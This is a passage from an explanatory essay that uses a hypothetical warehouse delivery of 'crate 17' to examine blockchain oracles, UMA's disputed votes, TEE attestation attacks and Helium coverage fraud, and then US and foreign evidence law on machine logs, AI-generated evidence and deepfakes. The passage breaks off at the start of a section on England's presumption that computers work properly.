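Some invented probabilities show how little the extra reporters add. Let the scale show about 212 kilograms with probability 0.99 if crate 17 is in the bay, and with probability 0.05 if it isn't. One reading of 212 then multiplies the odds that the crate arrived by

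0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8

Suppose a scale reports 212 with probability 0.99 when the crate is present and 0.05 when it is absent. If seven honest nodes relay that one scale's reading, the probabilities that all seven report 212 are the same, so their reports multiply the odds that the crate is present by 19.8, just as a single report would. Seven scales with fully independent errors, all reading 212, would multiply the odds by 19.8⁷, or more than a billion, although the errors of real instruments in one building are never fully independent.

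The seven nodes do protect against a node that misreports the scale's reading or fails to report it. If the scale signs its own readings, a single node can't alter them, and the other six are useful mainly as backups. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) asks what decentralisation has accomplished if all the outside information on a perfectly decentralised blockchain comes from a single source. For crate 17, the money for six more nodes would be better spent on a camera that somebody else owns.

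### Answers that stand unless someone disputes them

No price feed covers questions such as whether a robot delivered a crate undamaged. UMA is an oracle for questions that need human judgment, and Polymarket uses it to settle many of its markets. UMA calls it an optimistic oracle, because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. For crate 17, it would work as follows:

1. The parties post the question with detailed instructions for answering it, a reward, the size of the bond and a challenge period.
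2. Somebody proposes "yes" and deposits the bond.
3. If nobody disputes the answer during the challenge period, it becomes final. The proposer gets the bond back along with the reward.
4. Anyone who disagrees can deposit a bond too, which sends the question to a vote among people who hold UMA's tokens and have staked them, meaning that they have locked them up as a deposit.
5. The voters submit secret votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. An answer wins with at least 65 percent of the staked tokens. People who voted against the majority, or didn't vote, lose some of their stake to those who voted with it.

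UMA reports that it settles 99.8 percent of questions without a vote. This figure shows that the process is cheap, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a false answer that nobody notices is also settled without a vote.

Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* gives the bond as $750 and the reward as $2. According to UMA, a successful disputer receives half of the proposer's bond and an unsuccessful one loses their own. A stranger who disputes an answer therefore gains $375 or loses $750, so disputing is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. The buyer of crate 17 also has $50,000 at stake, so a dispute is worthwhile for the buyer even with a 2 percent chance of winning. In practice, the oracle depends on people like the buyer to watch it.

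A vote works best when anybody can check the evidence, as with the result of an election or a football match. UMA's voters can't enter bay B and would have to rely on whatever files the shipper and the buyer published. The robot's operator may hold most of those files. Voters also earn money by agreeing with the majority, so a voter who expects the others to believe a forged log has a reason to vote the same way.

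The question itself can be unclear. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that a contract on peace with Iran was unresolved in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". Another dispute concerned a company that sold bitcoin before a contract's deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards. The contract for crate 17 could fail in the same way if the robot delivers the crate at 14:55 and the signed record reaches the blockchain at 15:05. The parties should specify in advance whether the deadline applies to the delivery or to the record, and whether a crate that is halfway across the line has reached the bay.

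### The Ukraine vote of March 2025

In March 2025, UMA's voters approved an answer that contradicted public evidence. A Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, and traders had bought and sold about $7 million of it. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that somebody proposed "yes" although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Somebody else disputed the proposal, but the voters confirmed it. The contract paid holders of "yes" in full and holders of "no" nothing. The $7 million is trading volume, which counts every resale, so holders of "no" probably lost less than that.

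Polymarket called the vote an unprecedented attack by a large token holder, The Block reported at the time. Polymarket did not refund the losing traders, on the grounds that this was not a market failure. Traders in a later dispute allege in a July 2026 lawsuit that Polymarket's way of determining the truth is itself open to manipulation, Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

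UMA has since given approved parties a larger role. In August 2025, the security company OpenZeppelin published an audit of a "managed" version of the oracle (OpenZeppelin, 2025). UMA also began allowing only approved accounts to propose answers to Polymarket's questions. In a more recent version that OpenZeppelin audited, an approved resolver settles each undisputed request. Approved proposers should make fewer premature proposals, which caused more than half of the disputes that Liu and colleagues studied. But disputed answers still go to the token holders, so these changes don't prevent another vote like the one on Ukraine.

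### What it must cost to corrupt an oracle

UMA's defence against such votes is economic. UMA's older documentation accepts that anyone can corrupt a blockchain oracle for a price, and requires that price to exceed the possible profit. Let *W* be the value of all the tokens staked on a vote, *a* the share needed to win it, and *G* the most that an attacker could gain from a false answer. If attackers lose their whole stake, corruption doesn't pay as long as

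*aW* ≥ *G*, or equivalently *W* ≥ *G* / *a*

With *a* = 0.65, the $50,000 contract for crate 17 needs about $77,000 in stake, but the same stake usually secures many contracts. If 1,000 such contracts went to a vote together, attackers with 65 percent of the tokens could falsify all of them and lose their stake only once. They could gain $50 million, so the necessary stake would be about $77 million. UMA's older documentation therefore added up the possible profit from every contract that relied on the oracle.

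The formula also assumes that attackers lose everything they staked. UMA takes part of the stake of voters outside the majority, so a successful attack penalizes the honest voters. UMA expects the attackers to lose money through a fall in the token's price, since nobody can withdraw staked tokens for a week. If the price falls by a share *d*, the attackers lose *daW*. For example, if the total stake is $100 million and the price falls by 20 percent, attackers with 65 percent of the staked tokens would lose $13 million, so any false answer worth more than that would be profitable. Liu and colleagues object that a price fall is unrelated to the gain from a particular contract and doesn't compensate the people who were cheated.

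UMA acknowledges in its list of known issues that the guarantee may fail if attackers can bribe token holders for much less than the cost of buying their tokens.

Large contracts make it harder to keep the cost of controlling the vote above the possible gain, because the value of the controlling stake has to grow with the sums at risk, while the tokens' total value depends on what investors will pay for them. Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets from before June 2026 and estimated the possible gain from the money still bet on each one. In 24 of them, the gain exceeded the cost of the stake needed to control the vote. They don't claim that anybody attacked these markets, and the estimate is an upper limit, since an attacker would rarely hold every winning position.

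The proposed remedy adds a trusted reviewer. Token holders would still vote, but their stake would stay locked for a time after the payout. If somebody appealed and the reviewer found the vote wrong, the protocol would take the stake of those who voted for the false answer and use it to compensate the victims. The protocol would also hold a vote only if enough stake was behind it, and would pay voters for the work of checking. In a simulation with past data, payments of about $480 or less were enough for 99 percent of the markets that had sufficient stake, even in the most expensive scenario.

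That scenario assumes that voters spend an average of 20 minutes at a desk, at a cost of $4 each. Checking crate 17 would mean sending somebody to the warehouse, which could easily cost a hundred times as much, and the operator would have to let them in. The design also assumes that voters can establish the right answer from public evidence and that the reviewer doesn't make mistakes. A reviewer who can inspect the bay might as well do so before the contract pays.

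### Proofs about websites

Web pages, such as a carrier's tracking page, already hold much information about deliveries, but it is hard to prove to a blockchain what a page showed. When a browser opens a secure page, it and the website share secret keys, which the website uses to protect the data it sends. Anyone with these keys can check the data but could also have forged it, so a shipper can't prove what the tracking page showed just by saving the protected data.

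Town Crier, which Fan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2016, solves this with a trusted execution environment (TEE). A program inside Intel's SGX opens the web page itself, extracts the answer and signs it with an attested key. The server's operator can stop the program from answering but isn't supposed to be able to change the answer.

DECO, a 2020 design by Zhang and others from the same group, needs neither a TEE nor any change to the website. The shipper opens the tracking page together with a verifier, and each holds only part of the key that authenticates the website's messages. The shipper has to commit to the response, for example by sending the verifier a hash of it, before the verifier reveals its part, so the shipper can't use the whole key to forge a different response. The shipper can then prove a single fact, such as "status: delivered", without revealing the customer's name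 or the rest of the page. Anyone relying on the blockchain record still has to trust the verifier, because a verifier and shipper who colluded would together have the whole key.

Town Crier and DECO both show that a particular website gave a particular answer. If the website belongs to the warehouse operator, the contract receives whatever the operator's database lists for crate 17, and the proof is valid even if that entry is false.

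### Networks that relied on TEEs

A TEE can also read a sensor directly and report the result to a blockchain. Some blockchain networks admit any computer with a valid attestation. The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, disclosed on 30 September and 28 October 2025, undermined this admission check by letting researchers forge attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists the affected networks and their responses.

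WireTap demonstrated its attack on Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE. The researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret's test network and received its consensus seed, a secret meant only for approved machines. TEE.fail targeted test or laboratory versions of other systems, including Automata's attestation checker, a widely used program that runs on blockchains. The checker accepted a forged attestation. As with a false oracle report, the blockchain had correctly checked an untrue statement. Both attacks were demonstrations, and the essay reports no stolen money.

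The directly affected networks either moved to other arrangements or added lists of approved machines. Secret now lets computers in Microsoft's cloud join without manual approval because Microsoft vouches for their location with a signature. Other computers need to be on an approved list or win a vote. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced a joint effort to verify who physically holds the machines. None of the networks that published a response said it would stay open to anyone with only a valid attestation.

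The damage from a compromised trusted execution environment (TEE) depends on what the network uses its TEEs for. When several operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a false result, but any dishonest operator can leak a secret they all hold. In an oracle network that reports a crate's weight, an honest operator can expose a false report only if it has its own source for the weight.

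### Paying devices to prove coverage

Some blockchain networks pay people for physical services. In the Helium network, people own small radio stations, called hotspots, that provide wireless coverage for sensors and other devices. *Techno-Economic Assessment in Communications* (2023) reports that owners earn tokens for providing coverage, carrying data and helping to validate the network. Helium's founders could not inspect every hotspot, so they designed a check called proof of coverage.

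A hotspot sends out a radio beacon, and nearby hotspots report receiving it. If the reports fit the locations the owners registered, the network pays for the coverage. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network,Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) explains that the result depends on these reports, observations of the surroundings and oracles that validate them, and that collecting and comparing this evidence can be slow.

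The survey's other main example is Filecoin, which pays people to store data. Filecoin can require a mathematical proof that a computer still holds a file, and a typical proof is only about 49 kilobytes. Radio coverage can't be proved this way because it leaves no stored data to compute on. A witness report is an unproven claim sent from another device, and one person may own both the device that sends the beacon and the one that reports it.

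Owners of Helium hotspots have cheated by claiming false locations or coverage that didn't exist, earning token rewards that would otherwise have gone to honest hotspots. By early 2022, Helium had responded with a denylist of hotspots that no longer qualify for these rewards. The total loss can't be calculated from the length of the list, because a hotspot that cheats successfully looks honest. A denylist can also exclude honest owners whose readings look odd, for example because a hill reflects their signal.

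Helium has since moved proof of coverage to oracles outside the blockchain, according to the survey to improve efficiency. *GPoS* (2025) mentions other systems that check location differently. FOAM uses special devices that exchange ultrasound or radio signals, and BFT-PoLoc estimates a computer's position from internet delays.

Warehouse robots could check each other's positions in a similar way. If the crate robot claimed to be in bay B, nearby robots could report whether they had received its signal. This evidence would be much weaker if one operator owned all the robots, as with sensors that share an owner.

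### Blockchain or witnessed log

A blockchain is most useful when the parties can't agree on who should keep the record. Suppose crate 17 travels through four countries, and the shipper, two carriers, the buyer and an insurer all refuse to rely on one another's servers. On a public blockchain, any of them can add a record, but none can delete another's or show an inspector a different version. The record also survives if one of the companies goes bankrupt. The blockchain can also hold the $50,000, which matters to a shipper who would otherwise have to sue a buyer abroad.

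Like a blockchain, a signed log with outside witnesses exposes changes and conflicting versions. The log's keeper could still refuse an entry, such as an insurer's report of a damaged crate, but the insurer could then deposit the report with the witnesses or a second log. A log can't release money, but a bank or a lawyer can hold the payment and release it once the agreed records arrive.

The log also costs less to run. Breidenbach and colleagues estimated in 2020 that an Ethereum transaction using 100,000 units of gas, the network's measure of computation, cost about 60 cents. A Chainlink report from 31 nodes uses about 291,000 units, which would have cost about $1.75 at that rate. Fees have varied widely since then, and depositing one hash for many records spreads the cost. But for a warehouse that moves thousands of crates a day, a log with no fee per record is simpler.

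Mistakes are also easier to correct with a log than with a smart contract. If the insurer learns that the scale was weighing sand, a bank that hasn't yet released the payment can wait for an inspection. A smart contract will already have paid, unless its designers built in a delay and gave someone the power to stop the payment, which makes that person a trusted party.

The oracle projects have come to rely more on trusted parties. Chainlink chooses the nodes for its price feeds and doesn't let outsiders join, and the owner of the receiving program can add or remove nodes. UMA's newer versions use approved resolvers, and the TEE networks require some form of approval in addition to an attestation. These decisions may all be sensible, but they weaken the main argument for a blockchain, because parties who can agree on a list of approved reporters can probably agree on a list of witnesses for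 a log.

Helium and Filecoin are working networks that pay strangers for physical resources. A blockchain has a clear purpose there, because thousands of owners need small payments and have no contract with one another. Betting on weather readings is also a large business. Kalshi's climate and weather markets, which an ordinary company runs, were on pace for $1.1 billion in annual volume in August 2026, according to Gil.

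Blockchains for tracking goods have been less successful. The best-known one, TradeLens, was run by the shipping company Maersk and IBM, and shared shipping documents and events among carriers, ports and customs offices. In November 2022, the two companies announced that they would close it because it had not gained the industry-wide cooperation it needed. Tampering with records did not cause the failure, and a conventional database would have needed the same cooperation.

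The buyer, shipper and insurer of crate 17 have a contract, a common legal system and access to a bank. A signed log with a few independent witnesses would serve them at least as well as a blockchain, and they could spend the savings on a second sensor in bay B. If the shipper were in a country whose courts the buyer couldn't use, locking the payment in a smart contract might be worthwhile, but the parties would still have to agree on who checks that the crate is there.

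## Admissibility in court

If the dispute over crate 17 reaches a US federal court, the lawyers will argue about whether the robot's log is authentic, whether it is hearsay, whether the method behind it is reliable, and how much weight it deserves. A log can pass on one of these questions and fail on another. The court won't rule on whether the log is tamper-evident, because the Federal Rules of Evidence don't use that term.

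| Question | Who decides, and by what standard | For a jolt logged at 14:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic? | The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could say yes | Did this robot's recorder write the entry? |
| Is it hearsay? | The judge | Did a person make the statement out of court? |
| Is the method reliable? | The judge, who must find it more likely than not if the evidence amounts to expert opinion | Can anybody infer a fall from this jolt? |
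| How much weight does it deserve? | The jury, or the judge if there is no jury | Did crate 17 really fall? |

### Authenticating the robot's log

Authentication means showing a court that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. If the judge sees a 40 percent chance that the jolt entry came from the crate robot, but accepts that reasonable jurors could put the chance above 50 percent, the entry goes to the jury.

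Rule 901(b) lists ways to meet this standard, such as testimony from a witness with knowledge. Rule 901(b)(9), which fits machines best, covers evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. An engineer could explain how the accelerometer measures a jolt, how the recorder chains and signs its entries, and what the same model recorded in drop tests with crates.

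The engineer may not have to come to court, because since December 2017 two other rules have let a qualified person provide this kind of information in a certificate. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, such as the jolt entry. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, such as the image of the robot's storage module, SM-208. The party offering the evidence must notify the other side in writing before the trial and let it inspect the record and the certificate.

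Rule 902(14) requires "a process of digital identification", and its drafters mainly had hashes in mind. Lin, the laboratory examiner, would certify that the module and the copy have the same hash, and the court could accept the copy as authentic without hearing Lin testify. The certificate would not cover the module's history before Wednesday afternoon.

A certificate under Rule 902(13) must also attest to the system's accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes a case in Mississippi in which the court held that data on a UPS truck's movements were not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the accuracy of the process. A certificate for the crate robot's log should therefore describe calibration and tests and confirm which robot the file came from.

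The insurer's own technician could sign the certificate for the scale in bay B, but the qualified person who signs for the robot's log will probably work for the operator or the manufacturer. This is a minor problem if the insurer wants to use the log against the operator, since many courts treat a party's production of its own files in a lawsuit as evidence that they are authentic. It matters more if the operator offers the log against an injured worker, who may have no way to test the certificate's claims.

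Neither rule mentions digital signatures or hash chains, but a lawyer can present them as part of the evidence. A valid signature from the robot's key would help a jury find that the robot made the entry, if a witness or certificate explains who else could have used the key. The rules don't require signatures or hash chains, and a court can admit an unsigned text file if someone credible explains where it came from, so a measurement chain is mostly useful when the other side challenges the record.

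The drafters' notes to Rule 902(13) say that certifying a computer's output doesn't prevent an objection that the information is unreliable. For example, the operator could accept that the scale produced the line "212 kilograms" but argue that the scale was weighing sand.

### Gaps in custody, and weight

The custody record for module SM-208 has a gap of 43 and a half hours. US courts usually admit evidence despite such a gap and let the jury decide how much it matters. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a case about laboratory certificates for cocaine, the Supreme Court wrote that the prosecution must establish the chain of custody but need not call everyone who handled the evidence. It quoted an appeals court's statement that gaps normally affect the weight of evidence, not its admissibility. The remark is in a footnote and is not part of the holding, but it matches lower courts'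 practice.

In *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982), a federal appeals court held that a missing link in the chain of custody doesn't prevent admission as long as there is sufficient proof that the item is what it is claimed to be and hasn't been materially altered. Courts tend to ask for more proof when an item is easy to confuse or swap, such as a bag of white powder. SM-208 is easy to identify by its serial number, but its data are much easier to change than its housing. If the seal had arrived torn and the log's last entries had been missing, a judge would have a stronger reason to exclude the evidence. The hash-chain value that the insurer received at 14:03 would resolve most doubts about the log, but not about the video.

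After the judge admits the log, either side can still challenge it. The operator can call a witness to testify that the accelerometer had a history of recording false jolts, or that a loudspeaker near the robot could have caused one. Most of the technical detail in a measurement chain becomes useful at this stage, because the jury can compare an explanation for one reading with the readings from other sensors.

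A missing record is harder to use. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic data it should have preserved for a lawsuit, because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the data can't be restored or replaced. The judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side, but may tell jurors to presume that the lost data were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. A three-minute gap in the robot's heartbeats wouldn't prove that intent, and in the Tesla case the two sides disagreed about intent even after the missing file turned up. A contract that lets the insurer presume a missing file was unfavourable to the operator avoids the need to prove intent, at least between those two parties.

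### Machine statements and hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove the truth of what was stated. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion by a person, which raises the question of how to treat a reading from a scale.

The leading case is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border agents had arrested the defendant near the Mexican border in 2003, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said he had been on the Mexican side. One of the agents testified that she had recorded the location of the arrest with a handheld GPS receiver. Prosecutors then showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack on the US side and coordinates next to it.

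The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the image and the tack separately. A satellite image, like a photograph, makes no assertion, so it can't be hearsay. The labelled tack asserts that the coordinates belong to that spot, and it would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. But the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and saw that the program placed the tack automatically. Since no person had made the assertion, the hearsay rule did not apply, and the court upheld the conviction.

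The court acknowledged that a machine can malfunction or be tampered with, but it treated those concerns as questions of authentication. If the defendant had objected on that ground, the proponent would have had to show that Google Earth was reliable and accurate, for example through a witness who often used it. The defendant did not, so the case did not test the program's accuracy.

The line from the scale and the jolt entry are machine statements under this reasoning. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), another appeals court had also held that raw data from laboratory instruments were not statements by the technicians who ran them. A machine's log can still contain human statements. If a clerk typed "medical pumps" into the warehouse system and the robot copied it into its entry for crate 17, that description still comes from a person.

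Suppose Berg, the operator's site manager, writes in a report that the robot set the crate down normally. If the operator offers the report to prove that, it is hearsay. An exception covers records that a business routinely keeps, but in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court refused to apply an earlier version of it to a railway's accident report, because the report's main use was in litigation. If Berg instead writes that the robot dropped the crate, the insurer can normally use the report against the operator, because a party's own statements, and its employees' statements about their work, are not hearsay when an opponent offers them.

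The result is odder when the robot's software writes the report. A language model could turn the sensor data into a fluent account of the accident, including its cause. Nobody could cross-examine the model, yet by the logic of *Lizarraga-Tirado* its account isn't hearsay because no person wrote it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) takes a similar view of AI output in general. The committee, chaired by the federal judge Jesse Furman of New York, drafts changes to the federal evidence rules and has tried to address this with a new rule about reliability.

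### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, to rest on sufficient facts or data, and to result from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. The proponent must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. If an engineer testifies that a worn gripper caused crate 17 to fall, the judge will check the engineer's reasoning against them. If an AI system reaches the same conclusion and a warehouse clerk simply prints it out, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. The committee wanted to stop parties from avoiding the rule this way.

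*Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish a draft Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting, and opened it for public comment on 15 August. That version applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if it would count as expert testimony coming from a human witness. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

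The committee held two hearings on Rule 707 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some considered any rule premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a more precise term. Roth also rejected the criticism that the rule would encourage people to do without experts, because existing law already lets them.

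On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It redrafted the text around "artificial intelligence" and made three main changes:

- The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
- The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice.
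- The exemption for simple instruments is gone, because the new definition of AI is supposed to mark the limit.

Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators had access to it, which records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent hasn't shown the method to be reliable, although validation studies that show a low error rate may overcome that. An operator that keeps the robot's raw sensor data in a protected log would be in a much better position, because an expert could rerun the model on that data.

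The committee planned for technology experts to examine the redraft in the autumn. It met in Boston on 15 October 2026, the date that the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) had announced in June. After the meeting, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. It cited worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Mothballing would leave the text available for later use. Rule 707 remains a proposal with no legal force. Any new version needs further public comment, so the Texas Law Review essay puts the earliest effective date at December 2029.

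### A plain log or an AI's interpretation

The redraft would apply to some of the robot's records but probably not to its plain sensor readings. It covers evidence only when the evidence is a product of AI, no expert presents it, and it would count as expert testimony if a person said it. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. No court has applied this text, so the following table is an interpretation.

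| Record offered without an expert | Product of AI? | Expert opinion from a person? | Would the redraft apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scale reads 212 kilograms | No | No | No |
| The accelerometer registers a jolt | No | No | No |
| The robot's planning program logs "crate delivered" | Arguably | Probably not | Probably not |
| A vision model labels a shape as a worker | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
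| A model concludes that a worn gripper caused the fall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scale is the easiest case. It divides a raw number by a calibration factor and makes no prediction. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has named electric scales among the machines that Rule 707 doesn't cover. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) describes the rule as limited to output that amounts to an expert's opinion.

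The planning program is harder to classify. It makes decisions that affect the warehouse, so it seems to meet the definition of AI, and everything it logs could be called its product. But a person who had watched the robot could testify, without being an expert, that it delivered the crate, so the log entry doesn't meet the last condition. This is unfortunate for an overseer, because "crate delivered" looks like an observation but is the program's inference, and it may mean only that the planned route ended.

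The same applies to many records that people think of as sensor data. A list of objects around a robot comes from a model that interpreted lidar echoes or pixels, and a logged position may come from a program that matched them to a map. An operator could present both as measurements. If the log stored the raw reading and the interpretation as separate entries, each with the name and version of the program that produced it, a court could apply the right test to each.

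### The proposal to abolish Rule 901(b)(9)

Rule 707 wouldn't cover the scale, so its accuracy still falls under Rule 901(b)(9), which the law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to abolish. He argues that it doesn't belong among the rules on authentication because the other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways to identify a particular item, such as a letter or a recording, while this one concerns a machine that generates items. A machine's accuracy is a question of reliability, which he thinks judges should decide by the stricter standard.

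Capra agreed that Rule 901(b)(9) is "problematic" but advised against repeal because it might make it harder to authenticate simple machine evidence from devices such as scales and blood-pressure monitors. In November 2025, the committee called the rule an odd fit but left it unchanged. Under the committee's redraft of Rule 707, evidence that meets that rule's stricter test also satisfies Rule 901(b)(9). But output from an AI system that appears accurate could be authentic under Rule 901(b)(9) and still fail the Rule 707 test.

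The Texas Law Review essay tested Capra's concern by searching for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under Rule 901(b)(9). It found 19, involving evidence such as satellite data from a vehicle, phone contents and a witness's use of an Apple AirTag to track missing mail. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 cases. The proponent had relied on the rule in only two, and 13 opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another method of authentication. The essay therefore suggests that abolishing the rule might cause little disruption.

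The sample of 19 cases can't settle this, because judges rarely write opinions about evidence that nobody disputes. None of the cases involved a bathroom scale or a blood-pressure monitor, which may only mean that lawyers accept such readings without objection. The essay also acknowledges that a witness with knowledge need not show that a device is accurate. If Congress and the courts abolished Rule 901(b)(9) and adopted the redrafted Rule 707, the operator could authenticate the scale's reading with an employee who recognised the printout, and calibration would affect only the weight of the evidence. An injured worker would then have to find the calibration error, instead of the operator having to show that there was none.

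### Deepfakes

The committee has kept fabricated evidence separate from Rule 707. An acknowledged AI conclusion may be unreliable, but nobody disputes where it came from. A deepfake, a convincing fabrication made with AI, is offered as a genuine recording, so the question is authenticity. Under the present Rule 901, a witness who says that a video looks right will usually be enough to get it before the jury. Furman's committee has drafted an additional Rule 901(c) with two steps:

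1. A party that challenges an item as the work of generative AI must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated. Just calling it a deepfake isn't enough.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

A judge who sees a 40 percent chance that a recording is genuine would admit it today, but under the draft would have to exclude it after a successful challenge. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge won't ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake may deceive the witness too.

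Custody would matter more under this rule than it does now. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Capra has proposed eight facts that could support the first step, including inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata, the absence of the original file, and gaps in custody that create an opportunity for tampering. Brinsa, a commentator on AI, notes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. If the operator offered a video of crate 17 from a module with the same gap as SM-208, the gap could help an injured worker trigger the stricter test. The operator could respond with a hash that an independent party had received on the day of the accident.

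The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges in early 2026, and only 15 of the 931 who responded reported a deepfake challenge. The survey would miss fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the indictment dismissed. Nobody has established whether AI produced the material, and the rulemakers heard of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

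The committee's October meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to tell whether recordings are genuine. Brinsa quotes OpenAI's representative as doubting that a scientific method for detecting AI images will exist in the future. The Justice Department had argued in May that the existing rules were adequate. The committee has kept Rule 901(c) as a working draft that it could propose quickly if deepfake cases became common.

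The draft covers only generative AI, on the reasoning that other fakes are much easier to detect. That may be true of video, but it isn't true of sensor logs. Anyone can change "198 kilograms" to "212 kilograms" in an unsigned text file without leaving a visible or audible trace, and a challenger would have to contest the change under the ordinary rule. A signature or a hash held elsewhere would protect such files far more than the draft would.

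### Laws that presume integrity

Several legislatures and courts outside the federal system have written rules specifically for timestamps, hashes or blockchains. Many of these rules create a presumption, meaning the court accepts a fact unless the other side produces evidence against it.

Article 41 of eIDAS, the European Union's 2014 regulation on electronic signatures and related services, bars courts from rejecting a timestamp merely because it is electronic. A *qualified* timestamp, issued by a provider that a national authority has approved, also carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data bound to it are intact. If such a provider stamps the hash of the scale's line at 14:02:10, the operator would have to produce evidence that the stamp was wrong to dispute it. The presumption does not cover the time at which the scale took the reading.

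A 2024 amendment to the EU's eIDAS regulation added electronic ledgers. Records in a qualified ledger are presumed to be intact and in a unique and accurate chronological order. One or more approved providers must create and manage the ledger, establish the origin of its records and make any later change immediately detectable. An ordinary public blockchain doesn't qualify because it has no approved manager. A European court can still admit its records, but they don't carry the presumption. The same would apply to a robot log with outside witnesses unless an approved provider ran it.

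China's Supreme People's Court set an unusually explicit limit on what blockchain records can prove in its rules for online litigation, which took effect in August 2021. If a technical check matches a party's data with a blockchain record, a court may find that the data have not been altered since they were stored, unless there is strong enough evidence to the contrary. The other side can object to the storage platform, for example because the party that used it has an interest in it and interfered with it. If the other side argues that the data were already false when they were stored, the court considers how the data originated and whether other evidence supports them. It won't accept them as authentic if the party that submitted them can neither prove nor reasonably explain their origin and no other evidence corroborates them.

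Under a 2016 Vermont law, a blockchain record is self-authenticating if a qualified person states under oath when it entered the blockchain, when it was retrieved, and that keeping such records was a regular activity. Courts also presume that the recorded time and the identity of whoever made the record are correct. These presumptions do not extend to whether the contents are truthful or valid. If the shipper of crate 17 put "delivered at 14:02" on a blockchain, a Vermont court would presume that the recorded time of the entry was correct, but not that the delivery took place.

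India relies on a certificate instead of a presumption about the storage technology. Its evidence law, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, has required one since July 2024 each time a party submits an electronic record. The party and an expert each complete part of the standard form, and both must state the record's hash and the function that produced it. The form lists SHA-256 and the weaker SHA-1 and MD5. Like Lin's certificate, the Indian one does not establish whether anyone changed the file before it was hashed.

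| Law | What the court presumes or the certificate supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| EU, qualified timestamp | The time of stamping, and integrity since then | When the sensor made the reading, and whether it is true |
| EU, qualified ledger | Integrity and order of the records | Whether the records are true |
| China, blockchain storage | No alteration since storage | Whether the data were false before storage |
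| Vermont, blockchain record | Authenticity, time and identity of the recorder | Whether the contents are true |
| India, certificate with a hash | Which file the signatories certified | Anything that happened before hashing |

None of these laws presumes that a sensor's reading matches the ground truth, and there is a good reason for this. Let *p* be the probability that a signed line from the scale arrives intact. It is the same whether crate 17 or a pile of sand was on the plate, because the signing and storage work in the same way. Learning that the line is intact therefore multiplies the odds that the crate was there by

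*p* / *p* = 1

and leaves them unchanged. The reading itself, 212 kilograms, is evidence about the crate, and integrity lets the court use it. But its strength depends on the scale, on who had access to the plate, and on what other sensors recorded.

A presumption of truth would also unfairly favour the operator. The operator can usually timestamp a record first, so it could force everyone else to disprove its version of an accident.

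### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts have presumed that computers were working properly. Because this presumption covers the machine's operation, in practice it can support the accuracy of the machine's output as well as the integrity of its files.

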